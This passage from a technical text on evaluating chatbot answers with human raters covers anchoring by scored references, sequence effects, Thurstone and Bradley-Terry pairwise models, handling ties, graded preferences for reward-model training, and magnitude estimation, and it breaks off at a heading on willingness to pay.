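In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) had 77 crowdworkers rate chatbot replies to Reddit conversations. The workers could use any numbers they liked. About half also saw the reply a Reddit user had actually written, with a score of 100. Some workers rated readability and coherence on the same screen, and others rated them on separate screens.

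With the reference, the average score rose from 58.9 to 72.9 on the shared screen and from 61.3 to 69.0 on separate screens. The table shows agreement among the workers, measured by intraclass correlation.

| Screen | Property | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Readability | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Shared | Coherence | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Separate | Readability | 0.87 | 0.84 |
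| Separate | Coherence | 0.15 | 0.73 |

Agreement rose in three of the four comparisons, while scores moved closer to 100. Santhanam and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, and suggest it may explain why earlier researchers found that a reference makes raters more consistent. But the rise in scores does not prove that the workers became less accurate. When people can use any numbers, those without a reference have to invent their own unit, so an average of 59 is no more correct than one of 73. The reference may have given everyone the same unit. We can't tell from this experiment whether it did that or made the workers less accurate, because they saw the number and the example text together and nobody knew the true quality of the replies.

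For the same reason, the higher agreement does not prove that the ratings improved. Suppose a reply is worth 80, and five raters without a reference give it 65, 75, 80, 85 and 95. They disagree widely, but their average is exactly right. When shown a reference, they all mark the reply down because its approach differs from the reference's, and give it 58, 60, 60, 61 and 61. They now agree closely, but their average is 20 points too low, and the mean squared error of a single rating rises from 100 to about 401. Averaging over more raters can cancel the scattered errors in the first case, but not the shared error in the second.

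The results also suggest that people can agree for poor reasons. Workers who finished faster than average usually agreed with one another more than slower workers did, though these groups were small. Quick raters may rely on the same obvious cues, such as grammar or similarity to the reference.

Numbers can influence scores without any example text. Mellers and Birnbaum gave students instructions for judging proportions that included sample responses, up to 300 in some versions and up to 900 in others. Students who saw the larger samples gave much higher numbers for the same patterns, although the instructions allowed any number. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found that favourable feedback from readers or a previous judge also raised AI judges' scores in every configuration tested.

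The psychologist E. C. Poulton recommended avoiding the influence of other items and anchors by giving no examples, or by asking each person for only one judgment. Mellers and Birnbaum reply that people without examples think up their own, which the experimenter can neither see nor control. Asking for a single judgment has the same problem, since each person compares the item with whatever comes to mind. Their reply is convincing for chatbot ratings, because one rater may be thinking of the latest models and another of a clumsy customer service bot. Reference items at least give every rater the same comparison.

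Reference items should cover the low, middle and high parts of the scale, so that no single example pulls every score towards it. Each should come with a short reason for its score, and the set should include different styles, so that raters do not mistake a list or a friendly tone for quality. The references should usually answer different prompts from those in the task. An ideal answer to the same prompt encourages raters to look for matching words, and if it has the maximum score, they cannot reward an even better answer. Raters should not see earlier raters' scores, because those scores would influence them without explaining the scale.

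To test whether a reference is distorting the scores, the designer can give half the raters a different example of the same quality. If the scores of particular answers change, raters are reacting to features of the example. When raters can choose any number as a score, the designer can instead keep the example and change its score from 100 to 50, and all other scores should then halve. A third test uses answers whose order is known, such as versions of one text with different numbers of planted errors. If raters who see the reference separate these versions less clearly, the reference has made the ratings worse, even if raters agree more.

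### Setting up the batches

Every rater should get the items in a separate random order. The previous item can still influence a score, but the resulting error will vary between raters, so averaging their scores for the same item reduces it. If the items are shuffled once and everyone gets the same list, as in the data that Mathur and colleagues and Beck and colleagues used, the raters still share the error. If raters see several answers to one prompt in a row to save reading time, the designer should shuffle both the prompts and the answers within each prompt.

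Before the real task, raters should score about ten practice items, including some of the worst and best answers they are likely to see. Ten is a sensible number because, under the formula r/(t + 1), even a rater who started with no knowledge can use most of the scale by then. Practice scores should not enter the data. In the translation ratings, the pull of the previous item was weaker but still present after more than 60 items, so practice cannot replace random ordering.

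The reference items and their scores should stay the same for as long as the developer wants to compare results. Raters should be able to see them throughout the task, not just in the instructions. When models improve so much that nearly every answer beats the top reference, the scale needs a new upper end. The designer should then have raters score a sample of old answers on the new scale, instead of assuming that old and new scores are equivalent.

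To compare a new model with an older one, the designer should put answers from both in the same batch. If the January and June answers in the earlier example form a single batch of 0, 10, 20, 30, 50, 70, 80, 90 and 100, the answer of quality 50 gets 4.0 and the answer of quality 70 gets 5.0, which is the right order. In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) put speech systems from several years of competitions together in a new listening test instead of comparing the scores from the original tests.

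A wide mix leaves less of the scale for telling strong answers apart. By the range-frequency formula, answers of quality 80 and 90 are 0.9 points apart in the June batch, which also contains answers of 0 and 50, but 2.0 points apart in a batch of only 70, 80, 90 and 100. A developer choosing once between two strong models can therefore use a narrow batch, as long as nobody compares its scores with those from other batches. For scores that will train a reward model over many months, a wide, stable mix is better.

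Developers can correct old scores without rating the answers again by rearranging the formula to R = (J − (1 − w)F)/w. Including even a few old answers in each new batch is more reliable, since any change in their scores shows directly how far the scale has moved. The correction requires both batches to have the same worst and best answers, and it needs the right value of w. With w at 0.5, the January and June scores of 0.65 and 0.35 both become 0.5, as they should. But if the raters' real weight was 0.6, their scores would have been 0.62 and 0.38, and a correction that still used 0.5 would turn these into 0.44 and 0.56, making the answer seem better in June than in January.

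### Checking for sequence effects

Once the ratings are in, a regression shows how much raters relied on their previous score. The designer can fit

Sₜ = a + bSₜ₋₁ + cQₜ + dMₜ + error

where Sₜ is the rater's score for the current item and Sₜ₋₁ is the same rater's previous score. Qₜ is the average score that other raters gave the current item, and Mₜ is the average of the rater's other scores, leaving out the current one. If raters judge each item independently, b should be close to zero. A positive b means that scores move towards the previous one, and a negative b means that they move away from it.

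Qₜ must come from raters who saw the items in different orders, or it will hide part of the effect, as it probably did in the translation data. Mₜ is necessary because a lenient rater gives one high score after another even without a sequence effect. Subtracting each rater's mean from the scores is a common alternative, but it biases b in short batches. If one of 20 scores is above the rater's mean, the others must be slightly below it on average, which produces a b of about −0.05 when there is no effect. That is larger than the effect Mathur and colleagues found among good workers.

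If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the other terms explain half of their variance, a b of 0.03 reaches twice its standard error only after about 2,200 ratings, so the designer has to pool many raters to detect an effect this small. A b of 0.19, like that of the rejected workers, can be detected after roughly 100 ratings. A rater with a b that large probably isn't reading closely, and the designer can confirm this with the repeats and clear cases from the pilot.

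A b near zero can also result from two opposite effects cancelling out, since raters may move towards their last score and away from the last item. Adding Qₜ₋₁, the other raters' average score for the previous item, separates the two effects, as Matthews and Stewart did with true prices. If b is small and similar for all raters, random ordering is enough. If it is large for most of them, they are probably unsure how to use the scale, and clearer reference items or more practice should help more than a statistical correction.

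## Pairwise comparison: what a choice between two answers reveals

Many of the problems described so far arise because raters have to turn an impression into a number. A pairwise choice avoids this step, but a single choice shows only which answer the rater preferred. If raters judge the same pair many times, how often they choose each answer can also be used to estimate how far apart the two are.

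### From noisy impressions to distances

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out this estimate in the 1920s. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he notes that people do not always give the same verdict on the same pair. Suppose answers A and B have latent qualities q_A and q_B. On a given occasion, the rater's impressions of them are q_A + e_A and q_B + e_B, where e_A and e_B are random errors. The rater picks A if the impression of A is higher, which happens when e_B − e_A is less than q_A − q_B.

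Thurstone described five versions of the law. The simplest, Case V, assumes that the errors for every item follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ, and that the two errors in a comparison are independent. Their difference then has a standard deviation of σ√2, so A wins with probability

P = Φ((q_A − q_B)/(σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Solving for the distance gives q_A − q_B = σ√2 × Φ⁻¹(P). Since nobody knows σ, it becomes the unit of measurement.

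The Bradley-Terry model follows from the same argument if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which is a slightly lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution, and A wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

where s is latent quality divided by the scale of the errors. The distance s_A − s_B is therefore ln(P/(1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describe a psychological reason for each choice of errors. If an impression is the average of many small signals, its errors will be roughly normal, and if it is the strongest of many signals, they will often be close to Gumbel.

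The table converts win rates into distances. The last two columns use the just noticeable difference, set at 75% correct, as their unit.

| Win rate | Bradley-Terry units | Just noticeable differences, Bradley-Terry | Just noticeable differences, Thurstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 91% | 2.31 | 2.11 | 1.99 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.68 | 2.44 |
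| 99% | 4.60 | 4.18 | 3.45 |
| 100% | No finite value | No finite value | No finite value |

Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar results. They differ at the extremes, where the distance depends heavily on the assumed shape of the errors.

The word "noticeable" can be misleading here, because people can notice a difference between two answers without preferring either one. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) point out in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* that a blurred image and a grainy one look obviously different, yet people may find them equally bad. Likewise, a rater can see at once that one answer is a list and the other a paragraph, and still choose each half the time.

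If one answer wins every comparison, the data put no upper limit on the distance between the two answers. This happens often in small samples. An answer that wins 95% of comparisons in the long run has about a 60% chance of winning ten out of ten. In simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, keeping unanimous pairs made the estimated distances too large on average, and dropping them made the distances too small. They recommend adding a prior, which is a mild assumption that distances are moderate. This reduced the error considerably when there were few raters.

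### What comparison removes and what it adds

A severe rater marks both answers down, so severity cancels out when the rater chooses between them. Most differences in scale use also disappear, since a rater who would give both answers a 5 can still pick the better one. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk describe a case in which researchers collected ratings without comparisons for a well-known set of distorted images, in seven sessions with one type of distortion in each. The scales from the sessions did not match, and the researchers had to run eight further experiments to align them.

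Pairwise comparisons are still subject to position bias, the tendency to favour the answer on one side of the screen or the one that comes first. If this bias adds b to the log-odds that a rater picks the left-hand answer, the designer can estimate b by showing each pair in both orders, some time apart, and counting the pairs where the rater picks left both times and those where the rater picks right both times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ratio of the expected counts is e^(2b), whatever the difference in quality, because that difference raises the log-odds for the left side in one order by as much as it lowers them in the other. If a rater picks left twice for 22 pairs and right twice for 8, b is about 0.51, and the left side would win 62% of comparisons between equally good answers.

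Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, studies AI judges by showing them each pair of texts in both orders. If the two verdicts contradict each other, Li's method records a draw and doesn't keep track of which position won. It therefore needs extra repeats, with more in one order than in the other, to separate the error rates for the two orders. Recording the chosen position makes these extra repeats unnecessary.

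Even with random ordering, position bias shrinks estimated distances slightly. If the true distance is 1 and the bias b toward the left answer is 0.5, the better answer wins 82% of comparisons when it is on the left and 62% when it is on the right. The average of 72% gives an estimated distance of 0.94. Including b in the model recovers the full distance.

Seeing two answers together also changes what raters pay attention to. Someone who reads only an answer that recommends ibuprofen may not notice that it lacks a warning about kidneys, but the omission is obvious next to an answer that includes the warning. The comparison is useful when the difference matters, but less so when it draws attention to slightly neater formatting, which a user who sees only one answer would never notice.

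Choices can also break transitivity by forming a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. One rater can do this by attending to different features in each pair, but a group can produce a cycle even if every member is consistent. Suppose three raters rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each answer beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. Such cycles seem to matter little on leaderboards. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) report that statistical models designed to represent cycles predicted new Arena votes hardly any better. Cycles may be more common among individual answers, since a language model's score averages over many prompts.

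### Distances measured in noise

The main weakness of pairwise comparison is that it measures distance in units of rater noise. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, used handwriting samples to illustrate this. Suppose the errors for samples A, B and C have standard deviations of 2, 3 and 4.5, because people find C hardest to judge. If B is better than A by 2 units and C is better than B by 3, both win rates are 71%. Case V, which assumes equal noise, would treat the two gaps as equal, although the second is 50% larger. Thurstone thought equal noise was a safe assumption for lifted weights but doubted it for English compositions, which are much more like chatbot answers.

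Raters also differ in how noisy their comparisons are. In the table below, the true difference is always 1, and the errors in each rater's comparisons follow a logistic distribution.

| Rater | Noise scale | Picks the better answer | Inferred distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 88% | 2.0 |
| Careless | 2 | 62% | 0.5 |
| Equal mix of both | – | 75% | 1.11 |

The distance estimated from the mix depends on which raters are working. If careless raters made four choices out of five, the win rate would fall to 67% and the distance to 0.73. A developer might conclude that two models had become more alike when only the workforce had changed. Pooling also compresses large differences. With the equal mix, a true difference of 2 gives a win rate of 86% and a distance of 1.79, only 1.6 times the distance for a true difference of 1.

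A more serious problem is that an obvious trivial flaw can get the same distance as an obvious dangerous one. Suppose the answers in one pair differ only in a misspelling of "ibuprofen", while in another pair one answer recommends a fatal dose. If raters pick the better answer 98% of the time in both cases, both distances are 3.89. In theory, the fatal dose should push the win rate closer to 100%. But if raters click at random on 2% of pairs, no win rate can exceed 99% in the long run, and no distance can exceed 4.6. Collecting more choices does not help, and theorists have proved that even unlimited ordinal data can leave the best policy undetermined.

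The noise may also come from disagreement between raters. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each rater is perfectly consistent but has personal biases, so that the outcome varies only with who is judging. The distance between two answers then measures how widely raters agree, and they can agree almost unanimously about an unimportant difference. Thurstone allowed his law of comparative judgment to be used for a group only if the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features. Only retesting the same raters can show whether each one is inconsistent or two groups consistently disagree.

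#### Evidence from Arena

Some pairs are also harder to compare than others. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that random choices do not always reflect a small difference in value. Raters may split between a terse, accurate answer and a warm, vague one because they struggle to weigh accuracy against warmth.

Bakshi and colleagues looked for the opposite effect, that similar options are easy to compare because raters can concentrate on the few details that differ. They analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. A plain Bradley-Terry model gives each language model one score and predicts how often one model beats another from the difference between their scores. The analysis multiplied this difference by k for related models, so the log-odds of A beating B became k(s_A − s_B). Relative to unrelated models, k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from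 one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%.

Thurstone's general formula offers an explanation. It replaces σ√2 with √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B), where r is the correlation between the two errors. If a voter dislikes a style that two versions share, the dislike lowers the voter's view of both equally and cancels out in the comparison. A multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47, if the errors for unrelated models are uncorrelated.

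The size of the effect is uncertain. The multiplier for versions falls to about 1.2 when the analysis includes ties, and in a newer, smaller dataset the effect for versions alone could be due to chance. The order of the leaderboard barely changed. But a developer who uses a new version's win rate over the old one to measure how far apart they are may overestimate the improvement relative to gaps between unrelated models. Reward models might have the same problem, since some training pairs come from one model and others from two, but Bakshi and colleagues did not test this.

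#### Finding a better unit

Economists face the same difficulty when they infer values from people's choices. *logitr* (2022) warns that researchers cannot directly compare such estimates from different datasets, because the amount of noise may differ. One solution is to express every value in money. Dividing the estimated value of a feature by the estimated effect of price cancels the noise.

A designer of rating tasks could measure differences against a known flaw instead of money. Suppose raters also compare answers with and without one planted false statement, and the true difference is 0.5. The careful rater in the example puts these answers 1.0 apart and the original pair 2.0 apart, while the careless rater puts them 0.25 and 0.5 apart. For both raters, the original difference is twice the planted one. The method works only if raters are equally noisy on both kinds of pair. The Arena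 results suggest that noise may differ if the flawed answer is a near-copy of the original, so it is safer to write the flawed answer from scratch.

Statistical models can also estimate each rater's noise, as long as raters judge overlapping sets of items. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes versions of both models with a separate precision for each person, so that near-random raters get little weight. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) instead assumes that each rater sometimes follows the Bradley-Terry model and otherwise guesses. Pairs in which one answer is obviously better help researchers choose between these approaches, because a rater with low precision still gets them right, while one who guesses 40% of the time gets only 80% of them right. Neither approach corrects for noise that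 varies with the kind of answer, or gives a serious error, such as a fatal dose, more weight than a minor one, such as a misspelling.

### Ties

Many pairs have no clear winner. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that 18.7% of the Arena votes it analysed were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad". A "both are bad" vote records that neither answer met the voter's standard, which a plain comparison cannot show.

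Counting a tie as half a win for each side is simple but makes distances too small. Davidson's model, an extension of Bradley-Terry, treats a tie as a third outcome. If d is the distance between answers A and B, the chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are in the proportion e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : ν, where ν measures how readily raters call a tie. With d and ν both at 1, A wins 51% of votes, B wins 19% and 31% are ties. Half-wins turn this into a win rate of 66% and a distance of 0.66. Dropping the ties gives the correct distance of 1, but ignores the fact that ties are most likely when two answers are close, which fitting the whole model takes into account.

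Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found the same bias in simulations that counted ties as half-wins, and they advise against offering a tie option when the software cannot model ties. In that case, a forced choice is better, as long as raters who see no difference choose at random and not by position.

Researchers disagree about what a tie means. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three Arena datasets in which 30% to 40% of votes were ties. Ties were 37% more likely than average on very easy prompts and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, but their likelihood hardly depended on how close the two models' ratings were. Rating systems predicted later votes slightly better when they ignored ties in updating scores. By contrast, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties were concentrated among pairs of models with nearly even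 win rates. Bakshi and colleagues also found more ties between related models (43% to 44%) than between unrelated ones (35%).

These findings are compatible if a tie mainly reflects the two answers on the screen. A strong model and a weak one can both name the capital of France, so a tie on that question is good evidence that the answers are equally good but little evidence that the models are. Since a reward model needs to learn how good the answers are, the designer should keep ties for training. The "cannot judge" button suggested for rating scales is useful here too, but its responses should count as missing data, not as ties.

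### Which pairs to show

Pairs are most useful when raters sometimes disagree about them. After n comparisons, the standard error of a Bradley-Terry distance is about 1/√(nP(1 − P)), where P is the win rate. With 100 comparisons, that is 0.20 at a win rate of 50%, 0.23 at 75%, 0.46 at 95% and 1.01 at 99%. At 99%, changing a single vote changes the distance a great deal.

A large gap between two answers can be measured more precisely by comparing both with a third answer of intermediate quality. Suppose a designer has 400 votes to measure a gap that corresponds to a 99% win rate. If all the votes go to the direct comparison, the standard error is 0.50. With one answer halfway between and 200 votes on each step, it falls to 0.35. With three evenly spaced answers in between, it rises to 0.47 because the errors of the four steps add up. Steps of one to two just noticeable differences are therefore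 a sensible target. This fits the simulations by Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, in which estimates became unreliable when neighbouring items were more than two just noticeable differences apart.

Comparing only neighbours also takes far fewer votes than comparing every pair. When the order is unknown, the designer can update the scores as votes come in and pair answers with similar scores. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, simulated six ways of choosing pairs among 8, 16 or 32 sounds. Their own method, which pairs sounds with similar scores while keeping the whole set linked, recovered the order best. A more complex Bayesian method generally gave the most accurate scores. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairing. Because the raters were simulated, the results don't account for problems such as fatigue and position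 bias.

The comparisons must also connect all the items, because scores from unlinked groups cannot be compared, just as rewards for different prompts cannot. Even when the items are connected, the scores may not be finite. According to Hamilton and colleagues, the condition for finite scores is that, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. If every January answer loses to every June answer, the estimated gap between the two months' scores has no upper limit. Adding a few answers of intermediate quality usually solves this.

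Detecting a small difference between models takes many votes, even with well-chosen pairs. Lee calculates that a 90% chance of detecting a difference requires about 2.63/δ² decisive votes, where δ is the win rate minus one half. For a true win rate of 56%, that is 731 decisive votes. If 36% of all votes are ties or "both are bad", as on Arena, the test needs about 1,140 votes in total. When a smaller test finds no significant difference, the models may still differ.

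### When each pair gets one judgment

RLHF data rarely include enough judgments of a single pair to estimate its win rate. Sun and colleagues contrast Arena, where 130 models had averaged more than 26,000 matches each, with typical reward model data, where each answer appears in only one comparison. A thousand answers therefore yield 500 separate pairs, each with an observed win rate of 0% or 100%.

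The reward model learns the distances by generalising across pairs. Suppose the training data contain thousands of pairs in which one medical answer includes a relevant warning and the other doesn't, and raters prefer the one with the warning 90% of the time. A reward model that recognises the pattern will learn a gap of about 2.2, even though each pair was judged only once. If it cannot distinguish vital warnings from routine ones, it will give both the same gap. If raters always prefer answers with some feature, training keeps widening the gap, as it does with a unanimous vote, until the developers stop training or a penalty on large scores limits the gap.

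Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons, a neural network can recover the true differences in reward, but the proof assumes that rater noise has the same logistic distribution for every pair. They also argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the correct order. The correct order is enough for best-of-N sampling but not for reinforcement learning, as explained earlier.

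Pairs with a wider gap in quality get more accurate labels, but pairs that everyone labels correctly give little information about how far apart the answers are in quality. In an example by Sun and colleagues, raters label 67% of pairs correctly when both answers come from the same model. Doubling the spread in quality raises this to 78%, as does halving the raters' noise. They suggest comparing answers to different prompts, which tend to differ more in quality. However, some of that extra difference only reflects which prompt got better answers overall, and training on one prompt at a time does not use that part.

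A developer can check the learned distances by having 20 raters judge each of a few hundred new pairs. If the reward model predicts a win rate of 90% for a group of pairs and the actual rate is 75%, its distances for those pairs are about twice as large as the raters' choices support.

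## Measuring how strong a preference is

A reward model trained on choices infers how much better one response is from how consistently raters choose it, so it can penalize a misspelling as heavily as a fatal dose. Developers have tried to measure the strength of a preference more directly by asking raters to express it in words, in numbers of their own choosing or in money, or by inferring it from how quickly raters choose.

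### Graded preferences

Many developers collect graded preferences but hardly use the grades. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) give the example of Llama 3 in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. Its raters chose among four grades, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", but its developers treated the top two grades as the same and discarded the comparisons given the lower two.

One way to use the steps is to add a margin. Let Δ be the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the other, and let P(Δ) be the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater prefers it. The usual loss is −log P(Δ). With a margin it becomes

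−log P(Δ − m)

where m is larger for "much better" than for "slightly better". The reward model then has to open a gap m units wider to reach the same loss. Suppose 75% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Without a margin, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10. If every label carries a margin of 1, the best gap is 1.78. The developer chooses m, though, and nothing the raters said fixes its size.

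The other way is to use soft labels. The developer turns each step into a number z between 0 and 1 and minimises

−z log P(Δ) − (1 − z) log(1 − P(Δ))

This loss is lowest when Δ = ln(z/(1 − z)). A tie coded as 0.5 gives a gap of zero, and "slightly better" coded as 0.75 gives a gap of 1.10. If "much better" is coded as 0.95, the gap is 2.94, or 2.7 times as large as for "slightly better". If it is coded as 0.99, the gap is 4.60, or 4.2 times as large. Both codes sound reasonable, so here too the developer's choice largely determines in advance how much stronger a preference "much better" represents.

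Liu and colleagues propose giving the codes a fixed meaning by telling raters, for example, that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. They then assume that the mean of z over many raters equals the true share of people who prefer the answer. Under this assumption, they prove that finer labels make a reward model less prone to fitting noise. If the true share is 80%, yes-or-no labels average 0.8 with a variance of 0.16. Labels of 0.5 and 1, in a ratio of two to three, also average 0.8, but their variance is 0.06.

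In experiments by Liu and colleagues, reward models trained on labels with five levels picked the better answer more often than models trained on two when tested on RewardBench, a benchmark unlike the training data. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 81.0% for a small Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for a small Gemma model. It hardly changed on new pairs from the training dataset. However, the graded labels came from another reward model, not from people, and were generated in a way that made them correct on average. The experiments therefore don't test whether human raters' labels would meet that assumption. Liu and colleagues also coded the "slightly better" level as 0.8 instead of the 0.75 in their proposed instructions, which raises the target gap from 1.10 to 1.39.

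A deeper problem with the proposed definition is that raters must predict how many people would agree with them rather than judge how much better the answer is. Nearly everyone prefers "ibuprofen" spelled correctly, so a rater who follows the instructions should give the spelling correction the strongest label. That brings back the problem graded preferences were meant to solve.

#### Does "slightly" mean the same to two raters?

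Suppose Gita says "much better" when she perceives a difference of more than 0.5, and Hugo only when he perceives more than 1.5. If Gita judges a pair with a difference of 0.6 and Hugo judges one with a difference of 1.4, she will label hers "much better" and he will label his "slightly better". The reward model then learns a larger gap for Gita's pair, even though its difference is smaller. Pairwise choices cancel a rater's severity, but not how strictly the rater applies labels like "much better". HelpSteer3-Preference may contain an example, since its two groups of raters used the strong grades at very different rates.

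Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid the problem by comparing a rater's labels only with that rater's other labels. If one person called the first preference "clear" and the second "slight", their method trains the reward model to give the first pair a larger gap than the second, without specifying how much larger. For two such pairs with gaps Δ₁ and Δ₂, the loss is

−log[e^Δ₁/(e^Δ₁ + e^Δ₂ + 1)] − log[e^Δ₂/(e^Δ₂ + 1)]

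The first term rewards the model for ranking the clear preference above the slight one. The 1 in each denominator stands for a gap of zero, which both gaps should exceed. If the model gives the clear preference a gap of 2 and the slight one a gap of 1, the probability of the labels is 0.49. If it swaps the gaps, the probability falls to 0.22. The usual loss would be the same in both cases. A pair with no partner gets the usual loss, so a developer can mix graded and ungraded data.

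Kaufmann and colleagues tried this on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared about 10,000 pairs of model answers. Each pair has four judgments, and raters marked their preferences as slight or clear. For training, the researchers picked one of the four judgments at random, as if each pair had been judged once. The table shows scores on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, averaged over 30 runs.

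| Information about strength | Score |
|---|---|
| None (choices only) | 52.6% |
| Raters' own "slight" or "clear" | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6% |
| A random order | 47.7% |

The gain from the raters' own labels could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). On new MultiPref pairs it looked larger, at 73.9% against 70.9%, but a model trained on choices alone reached 74.2% when training stopped a third earlier. The labels may therefore have helped mostly by preventing overfitting. The result was weak partly because "slight" was much more common than "clear", which left a third of the pairs without a partner. Designers who plan to use the grades should check in a pilot that raters use all of them.

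Agreement worked better, but it requires four judgments per pair, and raters can agree widely about a minor difference. Its benefit also depends on how developers use it. When Kaufmann and colleagues turned the same agreement scores into soft labels, the benchmark score rose by only 0.5 points, which again could be due to chance. This is the closest test so far of soft labels on human data, and its result is much less encouraging than the simulated results from 2024. However, both benchmarks mainly test whether a reward model picks the right answer, so they could miss improvements in the gaps it assigns between answers.

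Before collecting many graded preferences, the designer can have all raters grade the same 30 pairs. If they pick the same winners but one says "slightly" twice as often as another, the designer should compare grades only within each rater. Examples of each grade also help, and they should include an obvious but trivial difference labelled "slightly better". Otherwise raters may use "much better" when they are sure which option is better, even if the difference is small.

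### Magnitude estimation

Magnitude estimation lets raters express any difference they perceive, because they choose their own numbers. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes a version in which each rater also chooses the number for a standard item and scores the other items relative to it. More often, the study's designer fixes that number.

Because the numbers express ratios, researchers usually combine them across raters with the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and converts the result back. Suppose one rater gives answer A 20 and answer B 10, while another gives A 100 and B 200. Each rates one answer twice as good as the other, but they disagree about which. The ordinary averages are 60 for A and 105 for B, so the preference of the rater who uses larger numbers decides the result. The geometric mean is 44.7 for both answers.

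The geometric mean corrects for raters using different units, but not for some raters giving more extreme ratios than others. If one rater calls an answer four times as good as another answer and a second rater calls it 16 times as good, the second rater has twice the influence, because log 16 is twice log 4. Zero also has no logarithm, so the designer has to forbid scores of zero or replace them with a small number, and the choice of number can change the result.

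Developers should not use the geometric mean across prompts. If the numbers are proportional to quality, a model that scores 160 and 10 on two prompts is better on average than one that scores 60 on both, because its mean is 85. The geometric means are 40 and 60, which reverses the order, much as compressed ratings did in the earlier example of two policies. Averaging across prompts also requires standards of equal quality. If each prompt has its own standard, always assigned 100, an answer that scores 200 against a poor standard may be worse than one that scores 100 against an excellent standard.

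#### RankME

The best-known use of the method for AI text is *RankME* (Novikova and colleagues, 2018), short for rank-based magnitude estimation. Raters see several systems' outputs for the same input and give each output a number relative to a reference sentence. Novikova and colleagues compared RankME with a six-point rating scale and with plain magnitude estimation, in which raters judge one output at a time. They used 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured facts into sentences, and three crowdworkers rated each output.

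The table shows agreement between raters (intraclass correlation). Some raters judged three properties in one task, and others judged each property in a separate task.

| Property | Tasks | Six-point scale | Plain magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Together | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Naturalness | Separate | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | Together | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
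| Overall quality | Separate | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | Together | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Informativeness | Separate | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

RankME had the highest agreement between raters whenever they judged the properties separately. But judging the properties separately often raised agreement more than changing the rating format did. For overall quality, it raised RankME's agreement from 0.10 to 0.68, while switching from the six-point scale to RankME raised agreement from 0.41 to 0.68. When raters judged all the properties together, the six-point scale had the highest agreement for informativeness.

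Part of the gain may come from anchoring. Unlike the six-point scale, plain magnitude estimation lets raters choose any number and gives them a scored reference. In the chatbot study by Santhanam and colleagues, described above, a scored reference by itself raised agreement. Anchoring explains the further gain from plain magnitude estimation to RankME less well, because both have a reference. That gain more likely comes from seeing the outputs side by side, which a designer could also offer with sliders. Santhanam and colleagues still recommend magnitude estimation, although only 42 of their 77 participants preferred it to a rating scale.

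More importantly for measuring strength, agreement does not show that the numbers have the right proportions. Novikova and colleagues also reduced the RankME scores to wins, losses and ties and fed them to TrueSkill, an algorithm that ranks players from the results of games. On all three properties, TrueSkill ranked the three systems in the same order as the original scores had, so the sizes of the scores added nothing to the ranking. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018) reports the largest application of RankME, in which crowdworkers produced more than 7,000 five-way rankings. The organisers again used TrueSkill for the final results, and they still could not separate 13 systems in the second-best group for naturalness.

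The choice of reference can also remove the benefit of letting raters choose their own numbers. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019), crowdworkers could score chatbot replies from 0 to 999, with a human's reply fixed at 100 as the gold standard. If raters accept that the human's reply is the best one, they will use only the numbers up to 100, as they would on an ordinary slider with a labelled top. A reference of middling quality leaves room for scores above and below it.

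### Willingness to pay

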